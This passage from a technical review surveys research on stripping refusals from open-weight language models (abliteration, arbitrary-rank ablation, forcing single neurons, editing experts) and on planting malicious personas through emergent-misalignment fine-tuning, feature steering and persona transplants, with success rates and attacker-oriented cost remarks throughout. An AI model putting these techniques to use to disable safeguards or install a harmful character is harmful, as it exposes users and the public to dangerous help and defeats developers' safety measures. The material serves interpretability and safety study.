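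The middle column of the table shows the difference W − W′. The matrix's columns are (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4), or 2r and 3r, so it has rank one. Anyone with a trusted reference copy of the weights can compute this difference. The edit removes one of the toy matrix's two output dimensions, but it would remove only one of 4,096 from a matrix that writes into a 4,096-dimensional stream.

The full procedure makes the same change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that supplies each token's starting vector. No part of the model can then write along r. Arditi and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to ablating r at every layer during a run.

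The equivalence fails in some architectures. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, rescale a block's output after the output matrix, multiplying each number by its own learned factor. With factors of 1 and 2, the output (0.8, −0.6), which scored 0, becomes (0.8, −1.2), which scores 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48, so it again contains some of the removed direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) points out that the plain edit is therefore incomplete in these models, which makes them look more resistant than they are.

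### How abliteration spread

Within months of the finding, hobbyists had worked out a repeatable procedure for abliteration. According to Young, the edit takes a few hundred contrasting prompts and one graphics processor, and fully automated tools are publicly available. Nine of the ten original models in his study already had versions on Hugging Face in which other people had removed the refusals.

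Editing the direction out of the weights is popular because it is convenient. It requires no training run, and automated tools let people do it without knowing what a residual stream is. It has little price advantage over fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, and Volkov's fine-tuning was about as cheap.

### Do newer models resist?

In 2026 the developer of one of these tools reported that removing a direction works well on older models but often fails on the latest ones. The developer offered an alternative, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which edits output matrices without looking for a refusal direction. It records each edited matrix's outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, then searches for a low-rank change that moves the harmful-prompt outputs towards the harmless-prompt outputs while leaving the latter unchanged. In Young's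 study, ARA's edits have rank 50, compared with one to six for the direction-based edits.

Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer releases. He edited each model with ARA and with three or four direction-based methods, under the same search budget and the same limit on how far the edit could shift the model's first token on harmless prompts. WildGuard, an automatic judge, counted the remaining refusals on 972 held-out harmful prompts. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more after editing.

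| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's account well. Both unedited models refused about equally often, direction-based edits worked much worse on the newer one, and ARA worked on both. The Qwen and Mistral pairs fit poorly. The newer large Qwen model refused more than its predecessor before editing, which is enough to explain the gap after direction-based edits, and it was ARA that worked less well on the newer model. The newer Mistral model's refusal rate was almost 18 points higher than the older one's before editing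 and about the same afterward, so the edits reduced refusal more in the newer model.

Several of these differences could be due to chance in the search. Young ran it once per method on each of the larger models, but twice on the small pair, with different random seeds. The second run changed the rate of remaining refusals in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2, and cut the small pair's ARA difference from +14.2 to zero. The OLMo pair's increase after direction-based edits was the only increase that exceeded this variation under both ways Young modelled it. The differences also depended on the prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model refused 49.3 points more than the older one on 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself, but 6.8 points less on the public prompt sets.

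Testing a model against only one editing method can wrongly suggest that it is immune to refusal removal. The plain difference-in-means edit left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of the harmful prompts, slightly more than the 89.3% it refused unedited, but ARA reduced its refusal rate to 0.6%.

Other people's edits also removed more refusals than Young's. His best version of Qwen3.8-27B still refused 14.0% of the prompts, while one on Hugging Face refused 1.4%. For Olmo-3.1-32B the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%. The average ability scores of these public versions stayed within a point of the original models' scores, so the refusals left in his experiment mostly reflect the limits he set on the search and are a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

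Nobody has explained why the newer OLMo model resisted direction-based edits. The rescaling step is not the main reason, because the gap was still 57 points when Young corrected one of the methods for it. He mentions another possible explanation from work on a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, which is that training a model to begin its refusals in many different ways may spread refusal over more directions. His experiment didn't measure this.

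### One direction or several

A good deal of later research disputes the claim in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper that a single direction mediates refusal. Joad and colleagues sorted refusals into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too vague to answer and questions that treat the model as a human being. They computed a direction for each category in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

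Yet steering with any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones. The wording differed. The direction from questions that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, and the one from vague questions produced short expressions of confusion.

The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. Removing a single-category direction usually turned fewer than a quarter of the original refusals into non-refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories did so for 87.1% of them on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama and 81.1% on Gemma. This mixed direction is still one vector, so removing it is still a rank-one change to each matrix. A model can therefore represent refusal with many more directions than an attacker has to remove.

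Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that break the stream down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small core of features that the categories share, plus a long tail of features for particular topics and styles. Each category's direction combines the core with its own part of the tail, so the directions differ but have much the same effect on whether the model refuses.

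*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety refusals could be steered along one dimension, but even five dimensions failed to capture refusal in general contexts. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to find cones of directions in which every direction can control refusal. The difference in means is therefore just one of many vectors that would work.

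*Refusal Steering* (2025) argues, less convincingly, that refusal is spread over many dimensions instead of lying in a single direction. Its evidence comes from refusal on sensitive topics in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, where the entries of the steering vector, ranked by size, fell off gradually. But a vector with many sizeable entries is still one direction. For example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) uses both of its coordinates, and subtracting it is still a rank-one edit.

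Young's results give an attacker no general reason to remove several directions instead of one. Young tested a refined single-direction edit and a method that removes a handful of directions for different clusters of harmful prompts. The single-direction edit left fewer refusals on six of the eight larger models, sometimes by a wide margin. On Qwen2.5-32B, it left 3.9%, compared with 42.7% for the multi-direction method. The exceptions were the older Mistral model and Olmo-3.1-32B; on Olmo, the single-direction edit left 65.0% and the multi-direction method 41.7%. Young's version of the multi-direction method differs from the published one and may understate how well it works.

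### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A model may recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Changing each had a different effect. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, suppressed the refusal but left the model's internal signal of harm in place.

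This complicates the usual method, which takes the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. These prompts differ both in whether the model recognizes harm and in whether it refuses, so the difference can capture both, and removing it may damage the model's recognition of harm as well as its refusals. The separation between recognition and refusal also suggests that an abliterated model can often still tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones. If so, it fails to refuse because recognizing harm no longer leads to refusal.

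### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the decision to refuse no longer has to be made at one point. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four such models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers to the same prompt did in general, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses. For one request to a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1.

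Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction made all four reasoning models they studied comply more with harmful requests, but less reliably than in models that don't reason in writing. Ablation also typically lowered the four models' scores on benign reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The lower reliability is probably good news for defenders, though all four models are small by current standards. Young switched reasoning off throughout his comparison, so his low refusal rates may not carry over to the way people use the newest models he tested.

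### Damage to other abilities

Ablation can also affect how the model processes harmless prompts. Suppose that harmful prompts score 6 along r on average and harmless ones score 1. The edit sets both to 0, a value that neither kind of prompt normally produces, so the later layers receive slightly unfamiliar input even when the prompt is harmless. Later methods try to limit this by leaving alone the part of the direction that overlaps with ordinary activity, or by restoring the original size of the weights after the edit.

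Arithmetic seems to degrade most. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), an earlier comparison of four tools, measured changes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. The gain is close to the test's standard error and may be chance, but the loss is more than a quarter of that model's original score. A small disturbance early in a calculation can spoil every later step, which would explain why maths is so sensitive. Large losses are avoidable, though, since two of the tools lowered scores by an average of only 0.28 and 0.13 points across three models.

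The 2026 study found similar results on bigger models. Across 42 edited models, the average change on five tests of knowledge, maths, coding and following instructions ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Some drops on individual tests were larger, such as the 13.2 points OLMo-2-32B lost on one coding test after being edited with ARA. When Young corrected the single-direction edit for the rescaling step in Gemma-4-31B, refusals fell by another 19.9 points, but the model's average ability score fell by 21.4 points.

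Attackers can easily overlook the loss of ability this edit causes. Abliteration tools usually check how much the edit shifts the probabilities of the first token on harmless prompts, but in Young's data this measure was unrelated to the loss. Divergence over whole answers predicted it, but only moderately.

### Compliance is not competence

Volkov warns that a model can comply and still produce gibberish, and this applies to abliteration too. Young ran a second classifier on the replies from his larger edited models that WildGuard did not count as refusals, and it judged 75.1% of them harmful. The rest presumably include evasions and answers too poor to help anyone.

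He also cites experiments that measure skill directly. In one, removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, and how often they succeeded depended on their size. Abliteration gives an attacker access to what the model can already do, which is not much for a weak model but could be a great deal for the strongest open-weight models. For the strongest models, ability before the edit is a better guide to the danger than the refusal rate.

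Even the refusal rate is hard to measure. Many tools detect refusals by looking for stock phrases such as apologies. On Young's edited models, the refusal rates from this method matched WildGuard's on average, but for a typical model the two differed by 7 points, in either direction. No human checked which was right.

### Whether the rest of the persona changes

An edited model keeps much of the assistant's manner, and often gives a dangerous answer and then warns against acting on it. When Young searched whole replies for stock phrases, he counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard did, mainly because warnings and disclaimers appeared late in long answers that otherwise complied. He also cites a study in which abliteration removed a model's refusals to discuss Taiwan but left a bias that depended on which Chinese script the user wrote in.

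The choice of prompts for computing the direction affects how much of the assistant's account of itself the edit removes. When Joad and colleagues removed only the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. Removing the direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed these refusals too. A model edited this way might well answer a question about its childhood as if it had one, where an assistant would normally point out that it is an AI.

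The edit also changes behavior that has nothing to do with dangerous requests. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave a decision task to models from two families and to abliterated versions from a single publisher. The task contained nothing to refuse, and the unedited models never refused in 10,800 decisions. In both families, the edited models made more optimistic decisions, used fewer words expressing uncertainty and wrote justifications of a different length. Their expressed confidence also shifted, but in opposite directions in the two families.

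Fafuła rejects the explanation that an uncensored model simply speaks more freely, because the original models were not refusing and because greater freedom should have moved confidence the same way in both families, which it did not. The second argument is stronger, since a habit of caution can affect a model's answers without producing a refusal. The evidence is limited because Fafuła registered only the prediction about optimism in advance, and the study covers only two families, both edited by one publisher. Still, the confidence result means that an attacker cannot predict from one model how the same edit will change the character of another.

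None of these changes amounts to a harmful persona. Work on Llama-3-8B that Young cites found one dominant direction for refusal and smaller orthogonal directions, including one for role-play, that only modified refusal. Similarly, steering away from the assistant along the Assistant Axis made harmful replies only slightly more common. Refusal and character appear separable enough that someone who wants a malicious model, not just a compliant one, has to add the malice with a separate edit.

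## Which neurons, heads and experts carry refusal

Abliteration edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so an attacker doesn't need to know which parts of the model carry refusal. If only a few neurons or attention heads were responsible, a much smaller edit might remove refusals. Several teams searched for such parts in 2026 and found some that strongly affect refusals, but in the one direct comparison, intervening on a single part did no better than removing the refusal direction.

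### Fifty neurons that control the wording

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for refusal neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. Before writing each token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. The researchers subtracted the average score of openings such as "Sure" from the average score of openings such as "Sorry". A positive gap means that the model will probably refuse.

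They ran each of 16 harmful prompts twice, once as written and once with the letters of its dangerous words scrambled, which disrupts the model's recognition of those words. They then gave each neuron an importance score:

I = c × Δa

Δa is the change in the neuron's activity between the two runs, and c is how much its output weights change the gap per unit of activity. A neuron whose activity falls by 3 and whose c is 2 scores −6, while one whose activity falls by 20 but whose c is 0.1 scores −2. The largest scores, ignoring the sign, therefore go to neurons that both react to the dangerous words and influence how the reply opens.

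The top 50 of the model's 350,208 feed-forward neurons were all in the last fifth of the network. Switching them off shrank the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts and by 56.6% on 200 new ones, while switching off 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the top 50 neurons' activity from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless prompts made the model refuse all six.

The full replies show that the 50 neurons mostly control how the model words a refusal, not whether it refuses. When Liu and colleagues switched the neurons off and gave the model 520 harmful prompts, the form of the reply changed on 80% of them. In 296 cases, a stock refusal became a warning. For example, when asked for a hacking tutorial, the model explained that hacking is illegal and can have severe legal consequences, instead of saying it was unable to assist. Another 96 replies were unclear, including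 some that began an article or a story on the requested subject. Only three counted as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. The warnings persisted even with 500 neurons switched off.

A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this. There, switching off the same 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into what the researchers counted as compliance. But the model wrote at most 60 tokens per reply, which may be too few to tell a warning from the start of an answer. The count on 520 prompts is better evidence because it is much larger and has a separate category for warnings.

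The method also works better on some models than others. Switching off 50 neurons cut the gap by 61% in one comparison in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

### Why another study found more compliance

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) report much larger effects in eight Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models. They subtracted each feed-forward neuron's average activity on 100 harmless prompts from its average on 100 harmful ones. They then switched off the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts.

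| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% |

The refusal rate fell by more than half in six of the eight models. However, Herring and colleagues detected refusals by keyword. A warning that hacking is illegal may contain no stock refusal phrase, so a keyword count can record it as compliance. Such replies became common in Qwen3-4B. The researchers also had a language model grade the replies on StrongREJECT, a scale that runs from refusal to compliance. The Llama models' scores rose by an average of only 6%, although their refusals had fallen by an average of 54 percentage points. The Qwen models' scores rose by 31%, which suggests more real compliance.

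How the neurons were chosen may explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues' formula favours neurons that affect the opening words. Herring and colleagues accepted any neuron that reacts to harmful prompts, which may include some that help decide whether to refuse. They also switched off a larger share of the network, 0.1%, which in Qwen3-4B would be 350 neurons instead of 50. The number alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B still gave warnings with 500 neurons switched off. The two studies' main results also come from different models, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between the models.

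The percentages in the table are less certain than they look. In another of the study's comparisons, the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refused 43.4% of prompts from the same benchmark, not 90%. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to having used fewer prompts to find the neurons, but the choice of neurons cannot affect an unmodified model, so something else about the test must have changed.

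Their experiments show that a small share of neurons strongly affects how often these models produce stock refusals. They also conclude that the refusal direction breaks down into fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, but the experiments don't establish this, because they chose neurons by activity and did not check whether the neurons' combined output points along the refusal direction.

### Forcing a single neuron

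*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) directly compares changing one neuron with removing the refusal direction. In each of seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they found a neuron that was strongly active on harmful prompts and nearly inactive on harmless ones. While the model ran, they held that neuron at a value of the opposite sign, well outside its normal range.

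With the chosen neuron forced, the models gave coherent replies without refusing to an average of 91.7% of 100 harmful prompts not used to choose the neurons. Removing the refusal direction from the same models achieved 93.1%. Forcing the neuron lowered MMLU scores by an average of 8.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing the direction. Adjusting the neuron according to how active it was on each prompt reduced the loss to 0.6 points, with a success rate of 90.4%, so an attacker who could remove the direction would gain nothing on either measure by targeting the neuron instead.

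Forcing a neuron to an extreme value not only removes its normal contribution but also makes it write a large vector that works against refusal. The experiment is therefore closer to steering than to ablation, and it does not show that refusal is stored in one neuron, although the paper's title could suggest this. In Qwen3-14B, Kazemi and colleagues found two more neurons, in other layers, that each suppressed refusal on its own, which suggests that someone can push a model away from refusing at several places.

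Their neuron in Qwen3-4B is in a middle layer, far from the 50 late neurons that change the wording. Holding it at its forced value produced a 98% success rate, while switching off the 50 late neurons produced almost no compliance. This may be because the middle layers determine whether the model refuses and the late layers determine how it phrases the refusal, but neither team tested this explanation.

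### Attention heads and backup neurons

A feed-forward neuron works on one token's vector at a time, so it cannot compare the words of a request. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) concludes that safety neurons can only transform or stabilise a signal already in the residual stream. Attention heads have to bring that signal from the dangerous words to the position where the reply begins.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of the weights of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B fits this account. Every weight change above their threshold was in the attention matrices, and none was at the refusal neurons they had identified. Safety training seems to have changed the inputs to those neurons but left the neurons themselves largely unchanged.

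*How Alignment Routes* (2026) traced refusal through Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each, a gate in a middle layer starts the refusal signal, and attention heads across later layers amplify it. Disabling the gate suppressed most of the later-head contributions the researchers tested. The gate is easy to miss because in Qwen3-8B it accounts for less than 1% of the direct effect on the output. According to the paper, the gate is not a complete refusal mechanism by itself. A single head may matter more in some models. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on Llama-2 in which disabling one head raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%.

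A single search for refusal neurons may miss some, because other parts of a model can take over from disabled ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, therefore searched three times in each of ten models that accept both images and text, silencing the neurons they had found before searching again. They found 48 to 130 neurons per model, and silencing all of them lowered refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. Most refusals probably remained, since the unedited models refused at least 79% of harmful text requests in a separate test.

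The same search found at most nine neurons per model for harmful images. Li and colleagues needed about five directions to capture how the models handle harmful text, but at least 50 for harmful images. An attacker or defender who has mapped refusal for text may therefore have learned little about how the same model handles images.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router picks a few feed-forward blocks, called experts, to process each token. This lets a developer add parameters without running all of them on every token. With this design, a handful of experts could specialise in refusing.

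In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) computed a separate refusal vector from each expert's output in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Steering with one expert's vector recovered 78% of the effect of steering the whole stream when they could choose the layer and token position freely, and 54% when they had to use the position that worked best for the whole stream.

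The researchers subtracted one expert's vector from the shared stream even for tokens that the router had not sent to that expert. The 78% result therefore shows that an expert's output can supply a usable direction, but not that the expert contains most of the refusal behaviour or that the model depends on it to refuse.

How often the router selects an expert is also an unreliable guide to whether that expert carries refusal. Earlier work identified "safety experts" as those the router selects more often on harmful prompts. Marbut and colleagues found that these gave better steering vectors than randomly chosen experts in only one of the three models, gpt-oss-20b. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt also reduced the effect of steering through experts at the fixed position from 76% to 46% of the whole-stream effect, possibly because attention carries refusals that depend on instructions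 in the prompt.

Those models are fairly small. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, studied GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters and 288 experts in most of its layers, with eight chosen for each token. They removed a single refusal direction from what three groups of components write to the residual stream: the attention stages, the dense feed-forward parts that every token passes through, and the experts. They tested every combination of these groups on 256 harmful prompts. The unedited model refused 94.9% of the prompts, and the model with all three groups edited refused 17.3%.

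| Parts edited | Fall in the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.039 |
| Dense parts | 0.016 |
| Experts | 0.148 |
| Attention and dense parts | 0.066 |
| Dense parts and experts | 0.295 |
| Attention and experts | 0.541 |
| All three | 0.776 |

Editing attention, the dense parts and the experts separately removed 0.039, 0.016 and 0.148, for a sum of 0.203. Editing all three together removed 0.776, so 0.573, or 74% of the total, can't be attributed to any single group. Most of this comes from the combination of attention and the experts. Editing both removed 0.541, which is 0.354 more than the sum of their separate effects. Combining the dense parts with the experts adds another 0.131, and combining attention with the dense parts adds 0.011. The remaining 0.077 appears only when all three groups are edited.

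A threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever the residual stream scores above 3 along the refusal direction, and that attention contributes 4, the experts 5 and the dense parts 2. Removing any one group leaves a score of at least 6, so the model still refuses. Removing both attention and the experts leaves 2, so it complies. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they studied only one model. They also warn that their figures describe the edit's effects and don't locate refusal in the model.

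After a permanent version of the edit to all three groups, the model still refused 62% of requests about violence on one benchmark, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods and services. Removing up to 12 directions fitted to the three most resistant categories still left refusal rates between 20% and 47%. The source of these remaining refusals is unknown. They offer little protection against some of the most serious misuse. On another benchmark, the edited model refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime and only 16% of those about chemical and biological threats.

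### A compact direction without a compact location

Changing a model's residual stream along one or a few directions can change whether it refuses, even if no small set of neurons, heads or experts produces the refusal. This is possible because thousands of components can each write a little along the same direction. In GLM-5.3-Flash, a single direction controlled most refusals, but removing it permanently meant changing 12,479 matrices.

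A single influential neuron need not write along the refusal direction. At the layer where Kazemi and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction, the best-aligned neuron had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 to 0.20, so most of what such a neuron writes lies in other directions.

There is strong evidence for a compact refusal direction in many models, though some categories of refusal are exceptions. Evidence that a small set of components carries refusal is weaker and varies between models. An attacker who wants compliance can use the direction without knowing which components produce it, and one who relied on a map of those components could edit one group and miss the rest. The three style modulation heads are a more compact location than any convincingly shown for refusal, but that pattern did not hold in larger models.

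A compact location for refusal would matter more to someone who wants to alter as few weights as possible. Permanently switching off the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B would change only 128,000 of its roughly four billion weights, but it would mostly replace the model's refusals with warnings.

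## Planting a harmful persona

A model without refusals still doesn't volunteer harmful advice in reply to an innocent question. An attacker has to give it a different character to get that behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can change a model's character by accident. They trained GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

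### Broad harm from narrow training

Insecure code doesn't cause the effect by itself. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. During pretraining, a model learns many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character because this makes the bad answers in the training data more likely, and the rest of that character's behaviour comes with it.

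Most later studies measure the effect in much the same way. The model answers eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, many times each. Another language model, the judge, scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned replies depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on a wider set of 48, so it makes little sense to rank figures from studies that used different questions, judges or models.

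Wang and colleagues describe two follow-ups suggesting that the effect is very compact. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in models as small as half a billion parameters, and with a rank-one LoRA on a single weight matrix. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 40% of replies were misaligned and 99% were coherent. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that adding a difference-in-means direction made a clean model misaligned, while ablating it made many different misaligned models safer. These results suggest that installing a harmful persona is about as easy as removing refusal.

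The attacker needs suitable training data, and merely unpleasant text doesn't work well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) lists five datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models generated every dataset known to cause it. To test human writing, the researchers searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. Many of the documents they found were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned replies, and 32% of that model's replies were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with under 10% of replies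 incoherent. The need for suitable data is a small obstacle, since researchers have published several of the working datasets.

### Steering a clean model into a harmful character

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for malicious personas in GPT-4o. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with the top thousand. The most effective feature, which they called the toxic persona, is most active in ordinary text on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

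Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open-weight models. They selected 126 promising features, 25 of which could make a clean model misaligned while keeping incoherent replies to at most 10%. The table compares each model's best feature with its most misaligned fine-tune.

| Model | Best single feature | Most misaligned fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
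| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The fine-tuning rates come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary has lower rates for Llama and Qwen, 22.9% and 24.6%, with no explanation for the difference. By the detailed results, steering beat fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models. Even this comparison is biased towards steering, since each steering figure is the best of 25 to 39 features at several strengths, while each fine-tuning figure is the best of three. The choice of features does matter, however, since the average best rate was 0.2% or less in the three models where Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 randomly chosen features.

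Nadaf extracted a persona from Qwen2.5-14B without using an autoencoder or a misaligned model. The model read the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in the residual stream reflected how the model represented the speaker. Across four subjects, including code and medicine, these differences lay largely within one small set of directions. Adding these directions to the untouched model at five increasing strengths produced misaligned replies 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time, with at least 98% of replies coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned replies, and the fine-tuned model used for comparison produced them 27.7% of the time.

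These rates are much higher than those Izawa and colleagues got by steering with persona vectors, where no intervention did much to bring out evil while keeping the text coherent. They used smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and required a coherence score of 80 instead of 50. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

### Moving a persona between models

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested whether a persona direction from one model would work in another. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and computed the direction as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned replies. They then added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source and had never seen the harmful data. Across three training runs, 2.83% of replies were misaligned, compared with about 1.1%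 for a random direction.

Larger runs gave a clearer result. The table shows the number of misaligned replies out of 2,000.

| Model that received the vector | Persona direction | Random direction | No vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71 | 18 | 11 |
| Model fine-tuned on secure code | 67 | 1 | 3 |

The misaligned replies covered all eight questions, so one odd question doesn't explain them. Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth training run because its model gave only one misaligned answer in 251 usable replies, too few to compute a direction from. An attacker who depends on this method therefore needs a source model that already gives misaligned answers often enough.

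The transplant produced misaligned replies less than 3% of the time, but the source models did so only about 2% to 5% of the time, so it reproduced much of their misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's models trained on bad medical advice should provide a better test, because they were misaligned about 22% of the time. Adding that persona's direction to the base model had only a modest effect, which differed clearly from the controls only at the highest strength.

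Removing a direction had a larger effect. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own persona direction in a band of layers cut misaligned replies from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left them near 22%. Ablating the persona direction in every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made more replies incoherent. Ablating the direction taken from the insecure-code models did not remove the behaviour, so a defender who has found one harmful persona can't count on ablating the same direction to remove another.

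It is unclear which models can express a transplanted persona. Drake and Eberstadt write that steering the base model mostly makes it incoherent. In another of their tests, however, the base model became misaligned while both instruction-tuned models resisted. The second result matters more for attackers, who would usually want to alter a chat model.

### Data, rank and the training method

Fine-tuning produced much stronger personas than the transplant, but only with the right data. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter chat model, bad medical advice led to 22.1% misaligned replies, good medical advice to 1.0% and insecure code to 0.1%. LoRA on the same insecure code produced 3.4%. They then varied the rank, with one training run at each:

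| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all replies | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The smallest edit thus did the most harm. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-one update has too little capacity to learn a separate skill of writing insecure code, so it strengthens an existing malicious character instead. With more capacity, they suggest, the model learns the skill without strengthening the character. Their measurements of the residual stream fit this explanation. The average change in the stream had a cosine similarity to the persona direction of +0.17 at rank one, +0.05 at rank 64, and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

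An attacker can't rely on low rank alone. When trained on insecure code, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice still gave about 24%, so the choice of data seems to matter more than the size of the edit. More explicitly harmful data isn't always more effective. Raters judged extreme-sports advice more explicitly harmful than the medical advice, but it produced only 6.4%.

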